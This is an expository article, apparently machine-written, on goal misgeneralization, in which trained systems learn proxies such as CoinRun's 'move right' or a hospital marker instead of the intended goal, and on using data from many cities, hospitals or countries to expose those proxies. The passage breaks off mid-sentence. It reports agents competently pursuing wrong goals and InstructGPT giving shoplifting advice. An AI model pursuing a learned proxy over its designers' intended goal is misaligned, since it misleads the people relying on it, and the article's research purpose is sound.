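# Using Varied Real-World Environments to Tell Intended Goals from Proxies

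## How a system comes to learn a proxy, and why other places might reveal it

Designers train a machine-learning system on data from a particular setting, and every setting has regularities that nobody intended. The system can learn to depend on one of these regularities instead of what its designers cared about. Its behaviour then looks right until the system is used in a setting where the regularity fails. Real places already differ in many ways, so data from several cities, hospitals or countries might reveal such a mistake before the system goes into use.

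The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The agent received 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind and added a control with an invisible coin. The agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had probably collected coins only by running into them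 by chance.

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to achieve in any setting, which in CoinRun was to reach the coin. The *learned objective* is what the trained system in effect pursues, which was the right-hand end of the level. Such an objective is a *proxy*, meaning that it leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. A *spurious feature* is an input feature that predicts the right answer in some settings but doesn't make it right, such as the end wall, which predicted reward in CoinRun. An *environment* is any setting with its own distribution of data, such as a city, a hospital or a set of game levels built to one rule. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) write each environment e as a probability distribution P(X, Y | E = e) over inputs X and correct answers Y.

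Only some training situations can help separate a proxy from the intended goal. If every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, as in all of CoinRun's training levels, then training in that situation can't penalize optimal pursuit of the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a *distinguishing situation* as one where some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a *regret*, measured by the intended goal, above a chosen threshold C. A policy's regret in a situation is how far its return (the total reward it collects, with later rewards discounted) falls short of the best achievable return there.

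### Wrong goals, lost skills and wrong rewards

An agent may also fail in a new setting because it can no longer do anything useful there. Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and during training a partner bot often led the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and accumulated penalties, even though its input included those penalties. It scored far worse than a random policy. Only the second failure is *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in a new setting.

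Langosco and colleagues quantify the distinction by calculating how probable an agent's path is under two accounts. The first assumes the agent was seeking a goal, averaging over many possible goals. The second assumes no goal and uses a collection of fixed policies. They define goal misgeneralization as cases where the first account fits better but the reward is low. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in anything large. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little extra tuning would enable it to do the task.

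A badly written reward is a separate problem. Shah and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, the reward function or other score they train with, and the behaviour that results. A mismatch between what they want and the training score is a specification error, and a mismatch between the training score and the behaviour is goal misgeneralization. In principle one can tell them apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. It scores high if the reward was misspecified, but the CoinRun agent's behaviour scored low, which points to goal misgeneralization.

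In practice, it can be hard to tell a misgeneralized goal from faulty feedback. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have misgeneralized its goal, or the raters may well have rewarded such answers, since OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The distinction matters because collecting feedback in more environments won't help if it favours the wrong thing in all of them.

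### Objectives written down and objectives read off behaviour

We can say that a network "pursues" something without meaning that it has a goal stored inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an objective that a system explicitly represents and uses to choose between options from a "behavioral objective", which an observer infers from what the system does. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but optimises nothing. An observer could assign it the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but would learn nothing by doing so.

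Where an explicit function exists, researchers can query it directly. A reward model is such a function: developers train it on human preferences, and it gives each answer a score that then steers the training of another system. *RewardExplainer* (2026) cites findings that these models can depend on superficial features with little bearing on quality. The procedure in *DynaCF* (2026) checks for this by editing. It takes a pair of answers in which one is preferred, rewrites the preferred one to strip out its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping the content, and recomputes the difference between the two scores. If the difference turns negative, surface style was deciding the preference. (Learning a reward function from several environments raises problems of its own.)

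If we can observe only a system's behaviour, we have to test it in a situation where the candidate objectives call for different actions. The CoinRun agent could be tested this way and also by examining its value estimates, because its training method produces two parts: a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, and an actor, which chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates rose sharply at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference, which suggested that the critic's proxy was "reach the wall". They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor shared the critic's proxy, it should have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases where it got that far, it carried on through. The actor's objective was "move right". Even a readable value function can therefore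 mislead us about the behaviour of an agent trained on it.

Behavioural evidence also has deeper limits. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, state that no established method reliably attributes goals to such systems. A system may fail because it lacks skill rather than because it has the wrong goal, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well while that serves its ends. Their language-model agent, asked to walk to a goal square, picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves in that set-up went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues therefore also decode the agent's internal activations to check its moves against its own map of the grid as well as the true one.

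Still, behaviour in new settings is often orderly enough to describe in terms of goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for every object. The scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training had required such consistency.

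It is harder to predict which feature an agent will learn. Brown and Young's agents mostly generalised by shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, matching colour rather than shape, 89% of the time.

### Why pooled training keeps the proxy

Most systems learn by *pooled training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). This method mixes the examples from all sources and picks the predictor f with the lowest average error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on a single example. The formula doesn't take into account why a feature predicts well, so training favours keeping any feature that lowers the average.

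*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that one can work out by hand. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The target is Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance σ², and X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1 is an after-effect of the target. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, and a linear model is trained on equal amounts of data from each. Predicting Y from X₁ alone, the only input that helps to produce it, leaves an average squared error of 15. The best linear rule with both inputs is roughly 0.06·X₁ + 0.94·X₂, and its error is below 1, so training on the pooled data favors this rule. Suppose that in a third environment an outside influence fixes X₂ at a million. The rule then predicts that Y is about 937,500, almost regardless of X₁.

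In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

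| Test of the jointly trained model | AUC |
|---|---|
| New images from both hospitals, mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai images only | 0.805 |
| NIH images only | 0.733 |
| Images from a third source, in Indiana | 0.815 |

Ranking the mixed images by hospital alone gives 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time for these two sites, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. So much of the 0.931 probably came from recognising the hospital, which doesn't help rank images from a single hospital. "Detect the hospital" is a goal only in a loose sense, since a classifier doesn't navigate anywhere, but the structure is the same as in CoinRun.

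Newer and much larger models have the same problem. *Foundation models* for pathology learn general features from huge collections of tissue images, and other developers then build diagnostic tools on them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports an evaluation of ten such models in which, for all but one, the medical centre a slide came from could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information affects the diagnosis. They took slides from two real centres in each of four cancer datasets and progressively strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis in the training data, while keeping the test data free of it. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger. The drop was substantial for most combinations of model and dataset, though two of the six models lost little accuracy on one breast-cancer dataset.

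### What a second place adds, and what nobody chose

The remedy depends on a record of where each example came from, which pooling discards. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a classifier that must tell cows from camels. In photographs from one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in photographs from another 90% do. A classifier trained on the pooled photographs can simply learn that green means cow. Comparing the two countries shows that the link between cows and grass varies, which is a reason to distrust it, while the shape of a cow stays the same. The arithmetic example shows the same pattern. The best weight on X₂, used together with X₁, is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, whereas X₁ used alone keeps a weight of exactly 1 in both. A feature that predicts well in one place and worse in another can then be identified as spurious.

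Differences between environments can come from a designer or from the world. Designed variation is the norm in simulators. In domain randomisation, developers draw training situations at random from a range they have set. More aggressively, an algorithm can search for the situations where the agent's regret is highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse that has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually lies. The algorithm can keep moving the cheese until the mouse goes for the cheese itself. Both methods can only vary what the simulator lets them vary. For their version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues had almost a hundred million generated training levels, which differed in layout and obstacles but not in where the coin was placed. Randomising the coin's position in some of the training levels largely cures the fault, but someone has to realise that the position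 needs to vary.

*Natural variation* is variation that occurs without being designed, such as differences between cities, hospital sites and seasons. It is often easy to obtain because the data already exist. It is also more realistic than designed variation, which is a poor substitute for it. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites evidence that robustness to synthetic changes doesn't guarantee robustness to natural ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) points to the same gap in WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets, where methods that excelled on synthetic tasks still lost substantial performance.

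Natural variation can include features that no designer would have listed. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with inverted colours. A network distinguished the two departments' images perfectly. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

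The drawback of real-world environments is that nobody chose which features change or kept the others still. Mount Sinai differed from the NIH in how common pneumonia was, but also in its patients, its equipment and how liberally its labels counted a case as positive. To isolate one factor, Zech and colleagues had to set the pneumonia rates themselves, using 10,000 patients drawn from each hospital. With a rate of 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of its images were positive, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using which hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

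A new place may also differ in many ways but preserve the correlation between the proxy and the intended goal. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses a distinction between *diversity shift*, in which test inputs come from a region unseen in training, and *correlation shift*, in which a spurious correlation weakens or reverses. Only correlation shift makes the proxy and the intended goal give different results. For example, photographs from a third country might show unfamiliar breeds of cow, all standing on grass, and a classifier that relies on grass would still identify them as cows.

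## Deciding whether the available environments can separate goal from proxy

A set of environments can expose a proxy only if it includes situations where pursuing the proxy achieves the intended goal less well than pursuing the goal itself. Designers can check this before training. They list the proxies that the system might plausibly learn and search the data from every environment for situations that separate each proxy from the goal. Then they count those situations and check that the training signal (the reward, label or human demonstration that the system learns from) favours the intended goal in them.

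Suppose a developer trains a car to give way to pedestrians by having it imitate human drivers. In the first city, almost everyone crosses at painted stripes, so the car could plausibly learn the proxy "slow down at stripes" instead. Footage from ten more cities where people cross the same way can't rule out this proxy, however much the buildings and weather vary. Footage from a city where people often cross mid-block does include situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy. But if drivers there rarely stop for these pedestrians, imitating them teaches the car not to stop either. That footage is a bad source of training examples, though it could still be used for testing if someone separately judges what the car should have done.

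The check covers only the proxies on the list, and it would have missed an oddity like Mount Sinai's inverted X-rays.

### How rare is too rare

A few distinguishing situations may not be enough, because training seldom finds a perfect policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalise this for an agent that learns by maximising its average return, the reinforcement-learning counterpart of pooled training. A share α of the training situations are distinguishing, and in the rest, pursuing the proxy optimally loses no return. In deployment, a larger share β are distinguishing. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible.

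By their first theorem, if α ≤ ε, then at least one policy that meets this standard is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls short of the best return there by more than βC, where C is the regret threshold that defines a distinguishing situation. They prove this by constructing a policy that acts optimally for the proxy in each distinguishing situation and loses more than C there under the intended goal. In all other situations, the policy pursues the proxy without any loss. Since it can't lose more than 1 in any situation, its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

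In the mouse and cheese example, suppose the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1 of every 1,000 training mazes, the best return in every maze is 1, and the tolerance is 0.01. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores 0 in the odd maze and averages 0.999. Its shortfall of 0.001 is a tenth of the tolerance, so training could stop there. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes in deployment, the same mouse averages 0.1. To rule it out at this tolerance, designers would need more than 10 odd mazes in every 1,000 during training, or more than 40 if missing the cheese reduced the return by only a quarter.

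This dilution is easy to overlook with real environments. Suppose fifty cities contribute equal amounts of footage, but only one has situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy. If those situations make up 5% of that city's footage, they make up 0.1% of the pooled footage, the same as in the maze example. Training on the pooled footage may still produce a car that pursues the proxy, even though the designers have data that could expose it. If they have kept the city labels, they can at least give that city more weight.

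The theorem proves only that the bad policy is possible. It doesn't model which of the near-optimal policies training tends to find, and nobody knows ε for a real training run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore measured the threshold in three kinds of maze, using domain randomisation and varying the share of distinguishing environments from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing share needed for correct behaviour |
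|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese, usually in a corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys, even more than the chests require | About 10% |

Below these shares the agents still did well in ordinary mazes and collected high returns by the proxy's measure in the distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills and learned the wrong goal. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish maze. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough, but they tried no smaller share. With thresholds that differ tenfold between simple mazes, no single percentage can serve as a rule for driving or medicine. (Training that seeks out high-regret situations copes with smaller shares, as the next section explains.)

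Even when a large share of environments are distinguishing, a system may receive less correction than that share implies, because the definition requires only *some* proxy-optimal policy to do badly. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one passes the cheese. The maze is distinguishing, but a mouse that happens to prefer the route with the cheese is never penalized for seeking the corner instead.

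Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that once designers find situations that separate the goal from the proxy, they can train in them, and that the reward there is reliable. Both assumptions are easier to meet in a simulator. A developer who works with recorded footage can't produce more mid-block crossings on request, and a reward function or labelling guide is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations.

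### What has to change between environments

For a classifier, which doesn't choose routes, the test is whether the relation between the spurious feature and the right answer changes from one environment to another. Papers often assume that environments are "sufficiently diverse" in this respect. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) splits that assumption into two conditions, either of which can hold without the other.

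Suppose a model predicts whether patients have a lung disease. Smoking is one direct cause, and a prescription for a certain drug is an after-effect. If every hospital prescribes the drug the same way, the prescription predicts the disease equally well everywhere and looks as trustworthy as a cause. *Descendant activation* rules this out by requiring that any set of inputs containing an after-effect predict differently in at least two environments, as it generally would if one hospital prescribed more freely. *Parent activation* is the same requirement for any set that omits a direct cause. It fails if smoking is equally common among all the hospitals' patients, because a model that ignores smoking then looks stable and comparing hospitals gives no reason to include it.

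Patel proves that when both conditions hold, and the disease arises from its causes in the same way everywhere, the stable sets of inputs are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no after-effect. There are usually several such sets, because adding an irrelevant input doesn't make a set unstable, and the smallest contains only the direct causes. Parent activation can fail even when every cause varies. For example, if one hospital's patients smoke so heavily that nearly all of them have the disease, differences in their other risks have almost no visible effect on who has it.

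With only two environments, a set of features can look stable even though it includes a feature too many or leaves one out. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, a 2025 paper, includes simulated cases of both errors, each with two features. In one case, two environments weren't enough to tell whether the right stable set was the first feature alone or the pair, and a third environment ruled out the pair. In another case, the first feature alone looked stable in two environments, but only the pair stayed stable in all three.

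It is also hard to tell from limited data whether a relation really differs between environments. Patel tried two natural designs for a statistical test that should wrongly reject a stable set 5% of the time. One did so 49% of the time, and the other always did. Patel's final design was better but still rejected stable sets too often. A developer using such a test could conclude that the environments expose a proxy when the apparent difference is an artefact of the test.

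### Why variety matters more than number

Environments can also differ too little to be of practical use. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much they differ with a *separation parameter*, γ. With the legitimate features held fixed, they average each spurious feature within each environment and find the largest gap between any one feature's highest and lowest averages. The parameter γ is the root mean square of this gap over the data. They study a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which environments differ only in how strongly the spurious features follow the answer. If that strength is the same in every environment, no amount of data can single out the legitimate features.

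If it does vary, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of legitimate ones and |E| the number of environments. Multiplying by |E| gives the total number of examples, and |E| cancels out. At a given separation, then, extra environments only spread the same total over more places, whereas halving the separation quadruples the total.

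This formula holds only under a further condition, which Zhou and colleagues call directional richness. The separation parameter γ depends on the feature that varies most across environments, so it can be large even when some *combination* of spurious features doesn't vary at all. Suppose a model estimates the severity of an illness, Y, and two of its inputs, the drug dose A = aY + noise and the hours of monitoring B = bY + noise, are after-effects of that severity. Three hospitals differ only in how intensively they treat patients.

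| Hospital | a | b | b − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Dose and monitoring each relate to severity differently in each hospital, so a comparison would flag both. But the two relationships change together from hospital to hospital, so the difference B − A equals Y + noise in all three. A predictor that adds B − A to its legitimate inputs can therefore lower its error in every hospital and pass any comparison between them. In a fourth hospital, with a = 3 and b = 2, B − A equals −Y + noise, and the added term lowers the estimate for the sickest patients.

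Zhou and colleagues detect such cases with a matrix. Write each environment's strengths as a vector μ, here (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). For every pair of environments take the difference of the two vectors, multiply it by its own transpose, and add up the results:

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ

The legitimate features are then identifiable, apart from exceptional coincidences, if the rank of F equals the number of spurious dimensions. In the example, every difference is a multiple of (1, 1), so all four entries of F are 6 and its rank is 1 instead of 2. Adding a hundred more hospitals with b = a + 1 would leave the rank at 1, but replacing the third hospital with one where a = 1 and b = 4 would raise it to 2, because F would then have 2 and 6 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

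Full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. That would be a very large number for images, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary. In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues used 20 features, 4 of them legitimate, and only 4 environments, where full rank would have required 17. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of selected features that were legitimate from 0.20, the level expected from random picking, to 1.0. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples raised this share from 0.70 to 1.0.

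Their results on photographs are weaker evidence. On Waterbirds, which has pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, they tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. IRM's accuracy on the group it classified worst rose from 0.74 in a low-diversity setting to 0.86 in a high-diversity one. But pooled training improved even more, from 0.68 to 0.84. The high-diversity setting had removed the link between bird and background that the training environments shared, which would help almost any method.

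A simulation in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) is consistent with the theory, but has a similar complication. A spurious feature matched the answer 99.9% of the time in one environment. As its match rate in the other environment rose from 70% to 80% and then 90%, IRM's worst test accuracy fell from 85% to 83% and then 76%. The environments became more alike, but the spurious feature also became a better predictor overall.

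Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, then finding the range of those correlations across environments. If the median range over all features is low, they advise collecting data from more varied places before collecting more from similar ones. The median can be high even if one proxy's correlation with the label never changes, so designers who suspect specific proxies should check the individual ranges, including those of combinations like B − A.

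### How many places are enough

Estimates of how many environments are needed differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions. At the low end, *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two environments besides the original one are enough to recover which variables cause which. The proof requires that causes form no loops, that the hidden noise terms and the observed variables determine each other one to one, and that only the distribution of the noise changes between environments, not the causal mechanisms. The paper compares the original environment to a control group and the others to treatment groups, but two real cities rarely resemble the arms of an experiment that closely.

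Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume much less about how environments are related. ("Domain" is their word for an environment.) They do assume that the training environments and the new ones are random draws from the same distribution over environments. They also assume that some single predictor has acceptable error in all of them. The learner picks the predictor whose worst error over the n training environments is lowest. With high probability, the share of new environments in which its error exceeds the chosen limit is then at most of the order of

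D log²(n) / n.

D, the *domain shattering dimension*, is the largest number of environments in which the available predictors can produce every pattern of success and failure. If D is 3, for instance, there are three cities such that, for each of their eight subsets, some predictor succeeds in every city in the subset and clearly fails in the others. D can be as small as 1 if the environments are much alike. Its upper bound grows with the flexibility of the predictors, so for a large neural network the bound alone is not very reassuring. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the share of environments where the predictor fails takes about twice as many training environments.

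Pooled training has no such guarantee. Dwork and colleagues compare a predictor with an error of 0.3 in every environment to one with no error in half the environments and an error of 0.5, the same as a coin toss, in the rest. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25.

I see two obstacles to applying this result to proxies.

Instead of drawing cities at random, developers collect data where they have offices, customers or permits, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a country unlike any of those places. The result also concerns only error, so a proxy counts as a success if its error is acceptable in nearly every place, even if it fails badly in the rest.

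Adding environments can't fully make up for having too little data from each. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of the form a/E + b examples per environment, where E is the number of environments. Adding environments shrinks the first term but not b. Zheng's bound on error in new environments also contains a term for how far they differ from the training environments, which nobody can calculate without data from the new ones. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the assumption of "sufficient and diverse training domains" impractical and the guarantees that depend on it weak.

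### Where to draw the dividing lines

All these results assume that the data is already divided into environments. In practice someone has to choose the division. Dividing by city is easy because every recording comes with a location, but the camera, the labelling contractor and the traffic law may also differ between cities. If the relation between a feature and the right answer changes from one city to another, the comparison can't show which of these differences was responsible.

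A new camera changes the inputs but not the right action, so a feature that stops predicting the right action under it may be a proxy. When a new law changes the right action itself, a feature's relation to that action can change even though the system should keep using the feature. For example, drivers in most of the United States may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City this is generally forbidden. A system with exactly the intended goal would respond differently to the same red light in the two places, so a method that rejects every feature with an unstable relation to the right action would wrongly reject the light. Giving the system the local rule as an input makes the relation stable again. Inconsistent labelling causes a similar problem. If one contractor marks people waiting at the kerb as "crossing" and another doesn't, even a perfect pedestrian detector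 will look unreliable.

The remedy is to record city, camera, labeller and law separately and look for pairs of environments that differ in only one of these, such as two camera models in the same city, or the same model in two cities with the same laws. A second contractor can relabel a sample of the footage at modest cost. If every car in one city has one camera model and every car in the other city has a different one, no analysis of those recordings can separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the city, and new data is needed.

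Some ways of dividing data into environments don't help separate goal from proxy. Splitting the cow photographs by day of the week, for example, would probably leave the same proportion of cows on grass in each half. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a quick check for environments that developers construct themselves, which is to measure how much the inputs reveal about which environment an example came from. If they reveal almost nothing, the paper argues, a penalty on differences between environments has almost no differences to penalize. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the environments will help, though, because they may differ by diversity shift alone.

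### Leaving the division to an algorithm

Lin and colleagues prove that if nobody recorded where the examples came from, an algorithm cannot in general find the environments in the pooled data without further assumptions or information. In their example, the data consist of a yes-or-no answer Y and two yes-or-no features, and two different processes could have produced them.

| | Stable feature | Spurious feature |
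|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | X₁ matches Y 75% of the time in both environments | X₂ matches Y 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other |
| Process 2 | X₂ matches Y 85% of the time in both environments | X₁ matches Y 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other |

When the two environments are mixed in equal parts, both processes give identical data. Both features match Y in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ does in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that sees only the mixture must treat the two processes alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. With environment labels, the match rates in each environment show which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for any such pooled distribution, another process with different stable features could have produced the same data.

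They tested the point on images of coloured handwritten digits. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one version and its colour in the other. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM with true environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
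| EIIL, which infers environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF, which gives more weight to a biased model's mistakes | 21.2% | 74.2% |

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) starts from a model trained on the pooled data and divides the examples so that the features this model relies on look unstable. This works if the first model relies heavily on the spurious feature. In the second version, the best single predictor was colour, which was also the right feature, so EIIL discarded it. LfF (learning from failure) also depends on the first model having learned the shortcut. Heterogeneous risk minimisation assumes that spurious features vary more between clusters of examples than causal ones do. Each assumption may be reasonable for a given problem, but you can't confirm it from the pooled data.

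*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) describes a circular problem. Designers need environments to find out which correlations are spurious, but they cannot define useful environments without already knowing this. The paper's method learns which environments to train on, but it draws them from a family of transformations, such as rotations or changes in the strength of a colour correlation. Someone has to specify that family, so they must already suspect rotation or colour.

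Side information, such as the time or location of each example, can sometimes replace full environment labels. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses such a variable to divide the data, searching for the division that makes spurious features look most unstable. They prove that the variable must meet two conditions. Once the stable features are known, it must carry no further information about the label. And for every spurious feature, some division based on the variable must make that feature unstable. The first condition explains why an algorithm can't divide the examples however it likes, because it could put every image whose shape fits its label in one group and the rest in another, which would make even a stable feature like shape look unstable.

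ZIN did better with more side information. On a task of recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, where smiling was correlated with gender in the training data, pooled training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN had the same accuracy with one recorded attribute, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when given the gender labels. An obvious way to divide the data isn't always the best one. In a house-price task, ZIN used the year of construction and had a mean squared error of 0.33 on newer houses, against 0.45 for IRM with ten-year periods that the researchers had marked off by hand.

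Their test on satellite data comes closest to the question of cities and countries. They trained models to classify land cover on data from outside Africa and tested them on data from Africa. Pooled training reached 58.3%, ZIN reached 62.5% using climate records and 66.1% using latitude and longitude, and EIIL reached 64.8% with no side information. Lin and colleagues say the result with climate was weaker because climate violates the first condition, since it helps determine what grows in a place. A city label violates the condition in the same way when the city's traffic law changes what a driver should do and the system has no other source for the rule.

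## Training on pooled data from many places

The simplest way to use several environments is to mix their data and train as usual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem shows that this can leave a proxy in place if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are too rare. The theorem doesn't establish whether real places have enough of these situations, so we need experiments to find out.

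### Sidewalk robots in 35 countries

In *Data scaling for navigation in unknown environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to steer small wheeled robots along sidewalks without a map. Four times a second, the network receives the latest image from the front camera and the distance and direction to a destination, and it outputs speed and turning commands for the next second. The intended goal is to reach the destination without hitting anything.

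The training data came from an online game in which members of the public drive real robots remotely. After discarding faulty recordings, Suomela and colleagues had 4,565 hours from 161 locations in 35 countries. The locations included urban, suburban, park, campus and rural settings. The recordings didn't include where each player was heading, so the researchers treated a point up to 150 m further along the robot's path as the destination. The network then learned to imitate what the player had done.

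This set-up allows an easy proxy. Each robot stays near its home base, so the recordings from one location repeat roughly the same route. On a single route, the camera image is often enough to predict the player's next move, so a network can imitate the players well without using the destination.

The tests used the same type of robot in Wuhan (China), Kisumu (Kenya), Port Louis (Mauritius) and Selebi Phikwe (Botswana). The routes were 250–400 m long, and the researchers divided them into 30 segments in total. Each policy attempted every segment three times. An attempt succeeded if the robot came within 10 m of the segment's end, and failed if the robot got stuck after a collision, strayed too far from the route to recover, or forced the operator to step in to prevent harm.

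The researchers compared policies trained on three datasets. For the policy trained without local data, they removed every recording made within 95 km of a test site.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m of progress | Average distance to first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours from the test location only | 1.86 | 39 m |
| 3,600 hours from 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
| The 3,600 hours plus 25 from each test location | 0.67 | 123 m |

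The policies trained at a single site tended to ignore the direction to the destination and repeat the route they had seen in training. This did no harm in Kisumu, because the test route never visits the same place twice and repeating it leads to every destination. The route in Wuhan passes through a central spot several times with a different destination each time, and the policy often left that spot in the wrong direction. Testing only in Kisumu would not have revealed this proxy. The policy for Selebi Phikwe only drove straight ahead and had a success rate of zero, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. It was the only policy whose 25 hours of training data didn't include the test route.

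Suomela and colleagues report no such habit in the policy trained on 153 other locations. It avoided obstacles, stopped for people and found intersections in places that were not in its training data. Its success rate per segment was very close to that of the policy trained with local data as well. The gap in the table is wider for distance to the first failure, which nearly doubled when local data was added.

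This policy failed most often by leaving the route, for instance by taking a wrong turn at an intersection or not turning round when the next destination was behind it. The researchers suspect noisy compass readings in the training data and a lack of longer-term planning, which would be problems with the policy's information or skill rather than its goal. But a leftover tendency to follow whatever path lies ahead would produce the same mistakes, and the experiment can't rule it out.

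It isn't obvious why training on more places would weaken the proxy. A network that recognised each of the 153 locations and repeated the usual route there would still imitate the players well, so adding similar locations doesn't necessarily add situations that penalize the proxy. A plausible explanation is that memorising 153 routes is much harder than memorising one, while "turn towards the destination" is a single rule that works in all of them. Suomela and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

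### More places or more hours

The policies in the table differ in both the amount and variety of their training data. To separate the two, Suomela and colleagues trained 21 more policies, varying the number of locations, up to 64, and the hours of data from each. None of these policies was trained on data from the test sites.

Adding locations helped even when the total number of hours stayed the same, which meant fewer hours from each place. Adding hours from the same locations made almost no difference, and two hours per location already seemed to be enough. With the total fixed at 128 hours, the failure rate roughly followed a power law in the number of locations N:

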